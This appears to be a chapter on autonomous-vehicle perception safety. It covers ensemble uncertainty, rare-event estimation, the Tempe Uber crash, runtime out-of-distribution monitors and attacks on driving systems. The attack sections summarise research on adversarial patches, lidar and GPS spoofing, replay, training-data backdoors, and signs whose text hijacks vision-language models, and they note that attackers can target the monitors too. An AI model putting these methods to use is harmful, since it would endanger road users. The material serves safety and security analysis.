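The usual measure of disagreement uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is zero when a network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads it evenly. For $M$ networks with outputs $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average output $\bar p$, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

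$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

This is the uncertainty of the average output minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The table shows this difference for four invented networks that classify an object as a pedestrian or a post.

| Probability of pedestrian from each network | $H(\bar p)$ | Average $H(p_m)$ | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
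| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The grey smudge should produce the top row, where all four networks give similar predictions with low confidence, so more data would not help. In the middle row, each network makes a confident prediction but the predictions conflict, which suggests a gap in the training data. A clearly visible pedestrian should produce the bottom row, but the same result would appear if all four networks had learned the same mistake.

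Such shared mistakes are likely because the networks learn from the same images, labels and list of classes. If five networks each failed on a tenth of unusual images and their failures were independent, all five would fail together on one unusual image in 100,000. If the failures come from a gap in the shared data, all five could fail together on close to one in ten. Networks trained without images of yellow raincoats may all classify a child wearing one as a road sign. They are more likely to disagree about a damp road, because each may draw the boundary between dry and wet in a different place. Monitors built from the same data can miss the same cases.

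### Estimating what nobody has recorded

Engineers can't list the events missing from their data, but they can estimate how often such events will occur. Alan Turing devised the method for wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a record contains $N$ events and $N_1$ types of event that occur exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next event is of an unseen type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

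To see why, we can treat an event chosen at random from the record as if it were the next one the vehicle will meet. Its type is missing from the rest of the record only if the event was the sole example of that type, which has probability $N_1/N$.

Suppose a company has recorded 1,000,000 driving events, and 2,000 types of event appear only once in the record. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next event will be of an unrecorded type by dividing the number of types seen once by the total number of events, which gives 0.2%. If the company's fleet meets 50,000 events a day, about 100 of them will be of types absent from the record.

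Recording more data may reduce the number of unseen events very slowly. The missing 0.2% could consist of 20,000 types, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of appearing in any given event. Another million events would capture only about a tenth of those types, and the fleet would still meet about 90 unseen events a day.

The estimate also depends on how narrowly event types are defined. "Dog on the road" may occur often in the record, while "dog on the road at dusk beside a parked van" occurs once. If the types are narrow enough, every event is unique and the formula gives 100%. The estimate does not measure danger, since a new type might be an unusual trailer that the vehicle handles well.

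For one particular kind of event that has never occurred, engineers can use the rule of three. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $N$ independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

which is the 95% upper bound. A million events without an overturned wheelchair are therefore compatible with a rate of three per million. At 50,000 events a day, that would be about one a week.

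Koopman compares the chance of dying in a car crash during one mile of driving to the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot with three tickets, each with odds of about 1 in 292 million. This implies roughly one death per 97 million miles. By the same rule, a company would need to drive about 292 million miles without a death to show from mileage alone, with 95% confidence, that its vehicles' death rate is no higher.

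Both calculations assume that future events will resemble the recorded ones. A million events from Phoenix may put an upper bound of three per million on meeting a snowplough, but that bound does not apply once the company starts operating in Boston. A change in the weather or in vehicle design can also invalidate the numbers, even if the fleet stays in the same city. Both calculations also assume that the events are independent. A million events from the same few streets provide much less information about a city than a million from all over it.

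### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a record of the software's outputs.

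| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
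| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as one. Every time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. When it kept a classification long enough to predict movement, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, so it never predicted that she would walk across.

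Correctly classifying the pedestrian might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

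The failure to recognise her may have resulted from a gap in the training data, since a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night is a rare combination of familiar things. The changing labels are consistent with that explanation, but also with an unstable detector that had been trained on many such people. NTSB's reports do not describe what the training data contained. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting such people, and operator training covered jaywalkers. The company therefore had ample opportunity to add such cases if its training data lacked them.

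The rest of the failure came from design choices. Engineers had programmed the software to discard an object's history when its class changed and to treat unidentified objects as static. They had also made it suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because they worried about false alarms. That second ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The software then began to slow the car only gradually, because it was designed not to brake at its maximum when this could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

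A rough calculation suggests that the discarded history may have mattered. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and build up to that rate at 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour. The woman was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. If it had correctly predicted her path at that moment, even with the wrong label, and reacted at once, the car would have had just enough room to stop.

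Uber later reran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That version changed several parts of the system at once, so the rerun can't show how much of the improvement came from better recognition. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

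### Rare-event datasets, simulation and pretrained models

Since 2025, researchers have published large collections of rare driving events. Waymo's contains 4,021 clips in categories such as construction, cyclists and debris. Xu and colleagues measured its value with a score from 4 to 10, based on human ratings of possible paths through each scene. Continuing a model's training on the clips (fine-tuning) raised its score on an internal test from 7.14 to 7.22. The gain may be small because only 2,037 of the clips are for training. Adding images from more cameras raised the score by the same amount again. The best entry listed on the public test scored 7.986, but it also used other data.

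Waymo's search for rare events can also miss some, because many of its rules use labels from software that detects and tracks objects. An object that the software missed may not trigger those rules. Waymo partly compensated by having people choose some scenes and by searching for unusual objects with Google's Gemini model.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, present a larger collection of 20,000 clips from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. They kept a clip only if something unusual made the recording vehicle change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes. This excludes harmless oddities, but it would also tend to exclude hazards the vehicle failed to react to.

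A driving model trained on these clips scored 64.98 out of 100 on the planning test, against 52.63 for the same model trained on NAVSIM, an existing driving benchmark. Some of that difference may come from the sensors rather than the rare events. Adding annotations that described the scene, explained the driving decision and assessed alternatives raised the score to 73.09. The other road users in this test replay their recorded movements whatever the model does, so the scores don't measure how well the model would recover from its own mistakes.

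Dashcams record many rare events that research vehicles miss, but they usually film only the view ahead. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a video-generating network to add the missing side and rear views. They then fine-tuned a driving model on the combined footage and tested the model in a simulator that responded to its actions.

| Fine-tuning data | Collision rate |
|---|---|
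| None | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 11.1% |
| The same, plus rare events with real side views | 0% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated side views | 0% |

Generated views did as well as real ones on collisions, but most of the improvement came from the randomly chosen drives. The test was also small. Liu and colleagues describe 53 events, but the published percentages match counts out of 17 or 18, such as 10 of 17 and 2 of 18. By the rule of three, if 18 independent trials produce no collisions, the true rate could still be up to about 17%. With 53 trials, it could still be nearly 6%. Adding generated views from Waymo's clips raised the collision rate back to 5.6% and worsened results at complex intersections. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of intersections with cones or people directing traffic in Waymo's data, and conclude that rare-event data must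 match the cases where the model needs to improve.

Vision-language models are trained on huge collections of images and text, which include many objects that driving datasets lack. However, recognising an object is not enough for driving. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 69.2% of multiple-choice questions about the geometry of a scene but gave acceptable coordinates only 2.4% of the time. No general model gave acceptable coordinates more than 2.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on driving data raised smaller open models to between 46% and 52%, so pretraining had not removed the need for driving data. Without fine-tuning, newer general models may do better than those tested.

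Open-vocabulary detectors, which can find objects outside a fixed list of classes, also rely on pretraining. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) notes that many of them still need a list of things to look for, so they can't be relied on to find an object nobody listed. It also notes that they miss concepts poorly represented in their training data. In example images from *OOVDet* (2026), a baseline detector often gave objects outside its vocabulary a familiar label with high confidence. The softmax problem can therefore persist even with a much longer list of classes.

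Adding missing training data may not correct a fault, even when engineers know what is missing. Koopman cites a March 2026 press report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its vehicles to stop for school buses. He suspects that such faults are harder to correct in networks trained to go straight from sensor data to driving, because engineers can't easily work out which examples would change the learned behaviour.

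## How cyber-attacks produce false or unfamiliar inputs

Snow and fallen cyclists turn up regardless of what a vehicle's networks find difficult. An attacker can look for the difficulty first and then supply the input that exploits it. Let $L(x)$ be 1 if a network fails dangerously on input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The risk from ordinary driving is an average over everything the vehicle meets, while the risk from an attacker is the worst case in the set $A$ of inputs that the attacker can produce:

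$$R_{\text{ordinary}} = \sum_x p(x)\,L(x) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{attack}} = \max_{x \in A} L(x)$$

An attacker who can find and reproduce a failure raises the second figure to 1, however rare that failure is in ordinary driving. The Good–Turing estimate and the rule of three don't help, because a million miles without a doctored road sign doesn't limit the chance of meeting one after somebody decides to make one.

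### Why a tiny change can reverse an answer

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong answer. In the standard formula, which Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, use, the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to an input $x$ so that the network $f$ changes its answer, while keeping the change below a limit $\epsilon$:

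$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

With a small enough $\epsilon$, a person sees no difference between the two images, but such a small change can still matter to the network. Suppose the score for "stop sign" is a weighted sum of a million pixel values, each with a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. Random noise that moves every value up or down by one level changes the score by about 1, because most of the contributions cancel. If every value instead moves one level in the direction that lowers the score, the contributions add up and the score falls by 1,000. Real networks are more complex, but close to a given image many behave enough like a weighted sum for this to work. A network that copes with ordinary sensor noise may therefore still fail on a deliberate change of the same size.

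Attackers who know the network's weights can calculate how to change an input so that the network produces an error. Those who don't can calculate a change using their own network, and it may also work on the vehicle's network. On a real road, the change must still work when printed, in sunlight and from a moving viewpoint, so physical attacks tend to use visible patches.

### Objects placed or altered in the scene

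An autonomous vehicle is easiest to attack through its surroundings. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls such attacks "indirect", as opposed to attacks that inject a signal into the sensor. In an indirect attack, the sensor works properly and accurately records a scene that the attacker has arranged. Markings on the pavement can mislead a lane detector, and patterned clothing can make a detector miss or mislabel a pedestrian.

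An attacker can arrange a false scene without using a solid object. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector cast false lane lines or obstacles in front of the camera for eight seconds at a time. The false features look real to human observers as well.

Mirrors can also cause false lidar readings. A lidar calculates an object's position by assuming that its pulse travelled out and back in a straight line. When a mirror redirects the pulse, the lidar reports an object where there is none, or receives no echo from an object that is there. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) confirmed both effects in controlled experiments with real mirrors and used them to disrupt object detection in Autoware, an open-source driving system. The attacker needs no electronics or knowledge of the software.

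Other attacks require access to the outside of the vehicle. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes scratched camera covers that make a network misjudge how far away a car is. The researchers optimised the scratches on nuScenes images and engraved them on real covers. A mechanic might well mistake the scratches for wear. In favourable conditions, the shift in estimated distance was much larger than the network's ordinary errors. The cameras were stationary in all the tests, with the target car first parked and then driving towards them, so the effect on a moving vehicle's cameras remains untested.

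An attacker can also use a vehicle as the object. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which a hostile vehicle appears to drive normally but influences a camera-based car's decisions over many cycles to try to divert it from its route. The physical test used a small model car.

The danger from a false scene depends on the driving situation. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks and defences, that hiding a nearby obstacle can lead directly to a collision, whereas a misread sign causes harm only in certain situations. For example, a car that misses a stop sign at an empty junction breaks the law but does not cause a collision.

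### False signals sent to a sensor

Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor a false physical signal so that it detects something that is not there or misses something real. The attacker usually has to be within range and have suitable equipment, but does not need to touch the vehicle.

A lidar detects reflections of its own laser pulses, but it can also register another laser's pulses as reflections. To make a false object appear at a chosen position, an attacker must time the pulses to match that position, which requires knowing the lidar's scan pattern. Many recent lidars randomise their timing, mainly to avoid interfering with one another, and this largely defeats such attacks. Hiding an object can take less precision, because a rapid stream of pulses can mask the real reflections. The network then receives data that contains a false object, which may make the car brake, or that has a gap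 where there is a pedestrian.

Lidar also helps a vehicle find its position, by matching the current point cloud to a map. False points can shift that match sideways. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, for three popular lidar-based methods in tests on ground vehicles. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to cities and indoor spaces, where plentiful landmarks had often made earlier versions fail. They also found that the vehicle's motion sensors could reveal the false movement.

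Satellite positioning, radar and motion sensors have similar weaknesses. A forged satellite signal can match the real one at first, then gradually move the receiver's calculated position away from the true one, so that no single step looks wrong. Sound at the right frequency can shake the tiny mechanical parts of an accelerometer or a camera stabiliser, and shaking the stabiliser blurs the image the network receives. Zhang and colleagues consider such acoustic attacks hard to carry out in practice because they need close range and precise alignment.

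### Data changed inside the vehicle's computers

If attackers can run code in the vehicle or intercept its internal messages, they can change the data after a working sensor has recorded it. This takes much deeper access than a physical patch, but it removes the problems of aiming, lighting and distance. Curran and colleagues describe an attack that altered sensor data through injected firmware code. It caused emergency braking or collisions in Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving system, even when the system combined camera and lidar data.

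In the same research, replay attacks, which store sensor data and play it back later, also caused accidents. Each replayed frame is a real recording of the road, and a network may label everything in it correctly. The frame is false only because it is out of date and may, for example, not show a pedestrian who has since stepped into the road.

Even a short delay in sensor data can be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a recorded nuScenes scene, but not the camera images. A widely used detector that combines data from the two sensors then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

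Attackers can also replay part of an image. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) describes an attack that covers a chosen object with a piece of earlier video and smooths the edges to make the join hard to see. The test footage came from roadside cameras in a connected-vehicle testbed in South Carolina. Vehicles in such systems may receive information from roadside cameras, so an attacker could deceive a car by tampering with roadside equipment.

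### Tampering with the training data

In the last route, attackers act before the vehicle is on the road. Xu and Li (2026), in *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks*, point out that attackers can interfere when an organisation collects, labels or cleans its data, or when it updates a model. They need access to the data or model supply chain, perhaps by contributing recordings or working for a labelling contractor, and may never go near a vehicle.

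Crude tampering with training data, such as mislabelling thousands of signs, worsens a network's overall performance, so ordinary tests may reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger, such as a particular sticker, with a wrong label. The trained network performs normally until the trigger appears in its input, and then it outputs the attacker's label. Zhang and colleagues cite a backdoor of this kind in a lidar detector. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri treat poisoned data and backdoors as threats to the data and training stages, separate from attacks on a finished network.

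Backdoors complicate the definition of an unknown input. The attacker put examples of the trigger into the training set, so an image containing the trigger may be reasonably probable under the training distribution. A monitor built from the same data could learn to treat the image as familiar.

### "Malicious" and "out of distribution" are different properties

The attack routes above can produce inputs that range from ordinary to very unusual. A large, garish patch on a stop sign is unusual, while a replayed recording of an empty street is as ordinary as the street was when the camera recorded it. The table compares these inputs with harmless ones.

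| | Ordinary content | Familiar image, slightly altered | Plainly unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No attacker** | A clear view of an empty street | The same street with faint sensor noise | The first electric scooter the network meets |
| **Attacker** | A replay of the empty street after a pedestrian has entered it | A street image with small, calculated pixel changes | A conspicuous patch on a stop sign |

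An OOD detector is built to flag the inputs in the right-hand column, but it cannot tell the scooter from the patch by their unfamiliarity alone. The two images in the left-hand column can be identical, pixel for pixel. If they are, no check on a single image can separate them, however good the estimate of the training distribution, and the vehicle needs other evidence, such as a timestamp or a second sensor.

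The middle column is less clear. Karunanayake and colleagues place adversarial inputs closest to the training data of all the shifts they consider. They class them as covariate shift, which fits the definition used earlier because a stop sign with altered pixels is still a stop sign. But an image can be very close to a familiar one and still have a tiny probability under the training distribution, because a camera might almost never produce that exact pattern of faint changes. A monitor that measured distance to the training images would probably pass such an image. One that used the exact probabilities could flag it, but nobody has those probabilities.

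Intent also separates attacks from accidents that resemble them. Karunanayake and colleagues call the white trailer in the 2016 Tesla crash a "natural adversarial example". It was not adversarial under the definition used here, because nobody had painted the trailer to deceive a car.

Attackers may target the monitor as well as the perception network. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish changes that make an unfamiliar input pass as familiar, which suppress an alarm, from changes that make a familiar input look unfamiliar, which trigger a false one. A false alarm could be the whole purpose of the attack if the vehicle responds to alarms by stopping. Xu and Li add that attackers can hide their changes within natural drift.

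### Patches against production cars

Many papers report high success rates for patches against detectors that researchers run themselves. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the patches also work on commercial cars. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the sign recognition in four recent models from leading brands. None of the makers publishes its software, so patches developed on other networks had to work on the cars' systems too.

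The researchers prepared three published attack methods on two networks each and tested them on the five pairs of car and sign that the cars supported, running each of the 30 resulting combinations three times. Two combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Both were attacks on the same car's stop-sign recognition, and both worked in all three runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as low as 37% for an attack that worked every time, or as high as 63% for one that failed every time.

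The cars started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph across a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, so the test shows little about patches at normal speed, at night or in rain. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild all three attacks from the published descriptions, although their versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the networks used to prepare the attacks.

They suggest that the cars' memory for signs explains part of the low success rate. Three of the four cars stored a sign for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and deleted it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments, all independent, and the patch works 90% of the time at each, it hides the sign on only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of approaches. A fake sign has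 to be detected only once, so if it works 10% of the time at each of the ten moments, it succeeds on 65% of approaches.

The memory effect is real, but the road results don't show that it stopped the patches. The car that two patches fooled had a memory for stop signs, and the one car without it resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' detectors may have affected the results more.

### Lidar spoofing at road speed

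Earlier physical tests of lidar spoofing used targets that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that tracks a moving lidar from up to 110 metres away. They used it to try to erase a pedestrian from the point cloud as a car with a lidar on its roof drove towards the pedestrian on a private road. The car travelled at up to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed.

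They tested two lidars. The Livox Horizon has randomised timing. The Hesai AT128 also has pulse fingerprinting, which lets it recognise its own pulses, and required a more elaborate attack. The table gives the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian, with and without the attack. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
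|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The Horizon result is strong. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, so a car that first detected the pedestrian at that range would probably not stop in time. The AT128 result is harder to interpret. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50% "success rate" there shows no effect. The attack made a large difference at longer distances.

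Those runs measured only detection, with a human driving. To test how driving software would respond, Sato and colleagues put a lidar on a small vehicle controlled by Autoware. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into the car during the attack, at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a spoofed wall and stayed stopped until the attack ended. These experiments therefore did not show lidar spoofing causing a self-driving vehicle to crash at road speed, although the two sets of results together make such a crash plausible.

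The attack was also less effective over wider angles. Against the Hesai XT32, another lidar with pulse fingerprinting, it removed 96% of points across a 20-degree sector, wide enough to hide a pedestrian, but only 38% across 60 degrees. Sato and colleagues also assumed a flat, straight road and a lidar at a known height, and their device could track only one lidar. The attack leaves a distinctive random pattern in the point cloud, which they think a vehicle could detect without much difficulty. In the table of combinations above, this attack is malicious and clearly unfamiliar.

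### Attacks on vehicles with several sensors

Most self-driving vehicles combine several sensors, so a camera may still capture an object that is missing from the lidar data. But most papers on attacks don't test that arrangement. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization had been evaluated against combined sensors.

An attacker could try to deceive the camera and lidar at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) inserted matching false objects into the camera and lidar data of recorded street scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The perception model accepted 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5%), including 88% of the false vehicles and 83% of the false pedestrians. This shows that agreement between sensors does not prove that an object exists. The researchers edited the data directly, so the test does not show whether anyone could send two matching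 signals to a moving car.

Some attacks may need much less than a complete phantom. Zhang and colleagues, again using recorded data, made a detector's label for a nearby vehicle switch between car and motorcycle. After half a second, the tracking software dropped the vehicle's history and the prediction software stopped forecasting its path. Uber's software made the same kind of error in Tempe without an attacker, discarding the woman's earlier positions each time her label changed. Whether this attack works depends on the tracker. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that simplified research systems can exaggerate an attack's effect, since a system such as Apollo smooths the paths of objects and may not forecast slow ones at all.

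### Signs that a language model reads as orders

Vision-language models introduce a new kind of error, in which a model can treat the text on a sign as a command. These models take in images and text together and follow instructions in ordinary language, but they don't reliably distinguish the instructions they should obey from words that appear in the picture. *CHAI*, a study of this weakness, used misleading signs against models that controlled simulated or real machines, including a driving agent and a real robotic vehicle. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes *CHAI* as the first academic exploration of such attacks on AI systems with physical bodies.

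The attacker needs only a printed sign and some idea of which words will work. The sign may look normal, because streets are full of text. Designers can't just make the model ignore all text, since a driver has to obey "ROAD CLOSED" but disregard an advertisement that says "TURN LEFT FOR BURGERS".

Patches work on these models as well, though less often in the published tests. *PhysPatch* (2025) reports a 35% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o for speed limit signs, compared with 30% for the best earlier method, on 100 images. GPT-4o is an old model and was not built to drive, so the figure is a poor guide to current vehicles. The Drive's February 2026 news report on *CHAI*, *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked*, said the attack was not necessarily a danger to existing self-driving vehicles yet. The risk would grow if makers gave such models more control to handle the rare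 events that driving datasets lack.

### Evidence from public roads

All the tests above are research demonstrations and don't measure how often people attack vehicles in traffic. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their device on public roads, but add that robotaxi companies may have countermeasures. The researchers warned makers of highly automated vehicles before publishing.

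In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They did not need to know how the cars' neural networks worked, and they relied on the cars' cautious programming rather than on making the networks mislabel an object.

Subtler attacks would be hard to count. When a patch hides a sign from a car, the car's records may look much like those for a sign it missed without any attack, unless somebody keeps and examines the images. Bystanders can't see the infrared light that lidar spoofers use. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that attacks are rare.

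### What the cybersecurity rules require

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Manufacturers and suppliers who follow it manage security from the first design until the vehicle goes out of service. For each part worth protecting, engineers identify how somemight attack it, rate the harm that could follow and judge how feasible the attack is. One method in the standard rates feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attacker would need. On these criteria, a printed patch is cheap and easy to place, while Sato and colleagues' tracking laser requires costly equipment and specialist skill. Under the standard, engineers choose which defences to use.

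UN Regulation 155 is legally binding in the countries that apply it. These include the members of the European Union, where it has covered all new cars since July 2024, but not the United States. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and then approval for each type of vehicle. It must also monitor its vehicles for attacks, be able to analyse attempted attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes forged satellite-positioning messages and tampering with the information a sensor collects. It does not set a maximum success rate for adversarial patches or require a monitor for unfamiliar images.

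The safety standard ISO 21448 covers distributional shift and gaps in the training data but explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats. Its assessment of the remaining risk is based partly on how often hazardous scenarios occur. Because an attacker can choose the scenario, the security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, uses a rating of the attacker's means instead. If a car misses a stop sign because snow covers it, the case falls under ISO 21448, but if an adversarial patch is the cause, it falls under ISO/SAE 21434, even though the perception network has made the same error and the same onboard monitor may have to catch it.

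## Monitors that compare an input with the training data

A common type of runtime monitor measures how much an input differs from the training data, without identifying the cause. For each input $x$, the monitor computes a score $s(x)$ that should rise as the input becomes less familiar. It raises an alarm when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ that engineers set in advance.

Engineers can set the threshold with familiar images that they kept out of the monitor's training. If 5% of those images score above $t$, the false alarm rate on similar images will be about 5%. The miss rate depends on which unfamiliar inputs turn up. Suppose, for example, that the scores for each kind of image follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and that the mean is 0 for familiar images, 3 for foggy images and 1 for images with a stroller.

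| Threshold | False alarm rate | Foggy images missed | Stroller images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 9% | 74% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% | 91% |

A team that tested this monitor only in fog would think it far more reliable than it is.

### Scores computed from the image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. The score is the reconstruction error, which adds up the squared differences between the original pixels $x$ and the rebuilt pixels $\hat{x}$:

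$$s(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) used an autoencoder that compressed about 150,000 pixel values into 1,024 numbers. That few numbers can't describe every possible image, so the network learns to store patterns common in its training images. It should rebuild other images less accurately.

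The reconstruction error weights every pixel equally. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 40 high fills only 1.6% of a 224-by-224 image, so a badly rebuilt pedestrian may add less to the score than small errors across the road surface. Harmless details can also raise the score. In Cai and Koutsoukos's driving simulation, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed limit sign badly, and the score stayed high until the car had passed it. An autoencoder can also copy edges and colours so well that it rebuilds unfamiliar objects accurately. Ferreira and colleagues add that two networks may learn different features from the same images, so the autoencoder may accurately rebuild an image that the perception network misinterprets.

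To reduce the effect of irrelevant details, Cai and Koutsoukos weighted each pixel's error by an estimate of that pixel's influence on the perception network's output. The weighting delayed the detection of heavy rain by about four frames. They consider the delay reasonable because the initial increase in rain hardly affected the network's output. But if the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian's pixels may have little influence on its output, and the weighted monitor would then miss the pedestrian too.

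A generative model offers a more direct score, the negative logarithm of the estimated probability density:

$$s(x) = -\log \hat{p}(x)$$

This method follows the definition of an OOD input almost literally, but it can fail even when the model's densities are exactly right. Suppose that the 150,000 pixel values in an image varied independently, each following a bell curve around its own average. Apart from a constant, the score would be half the sum of the squared deviations, with each deviation measured in standard deviations. An ordinary image would score about 75,000. An image with every pixel at its average would score 0, which would rate it as the most familiar input possible, although it would be a featureless blur that no camera had recorded. Real generative models can also give very smooth images a high density. Engineers can flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones,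 which catches the blur but departs from the rule that only low-density inputs are OOD.

### Scores computed from internal layers

Some monitors use a perception network's activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute from an image. Let $h$ be the list of activations in one layer for the new image. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $h$ lies from the average $\mu_c$ of the training examples of class $c$, and allows for the way the features usually vary together:

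$$D_c(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The monitor's score is the distance to the nearest class. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The point (2, −2) is much more unusual because the features almost never move that far in opposite directions.

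The distance works well if each class forms one bell-shaped cluster. But with 1,024 features, $\Sigma$ has 524,800 separate entries, and estimating them takes a lot of data. The method also fails if the network gives an electric scooter rider nearly the same features as a pedestrian, because no distance between features will reveal the difference.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters. It adds up the distances from $h$ to its $k$ closest training examples:

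$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \|h - h_{(i)}\|$$

A damp road that falls between a cluster of dry roads and a cluster of wet ones would be far from both and score high. But the monitor has to store and search the training examples. When Cai and Koutsoukos applied the formula to raw pixels, with 8,160 stored images and $k = 10$, each check took about two seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers 55 metres in that time. Searching shorter lists of features is faster.

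A cheaper method records the lowest value $l_j$ and highest value $u_j$ that each neuron $j$ produced on the training data. The score is the number of neurons outside their range:

$$s(x) = \#\{j : h_j < l_j \ \text{or}\ h_j > u_j\}$$

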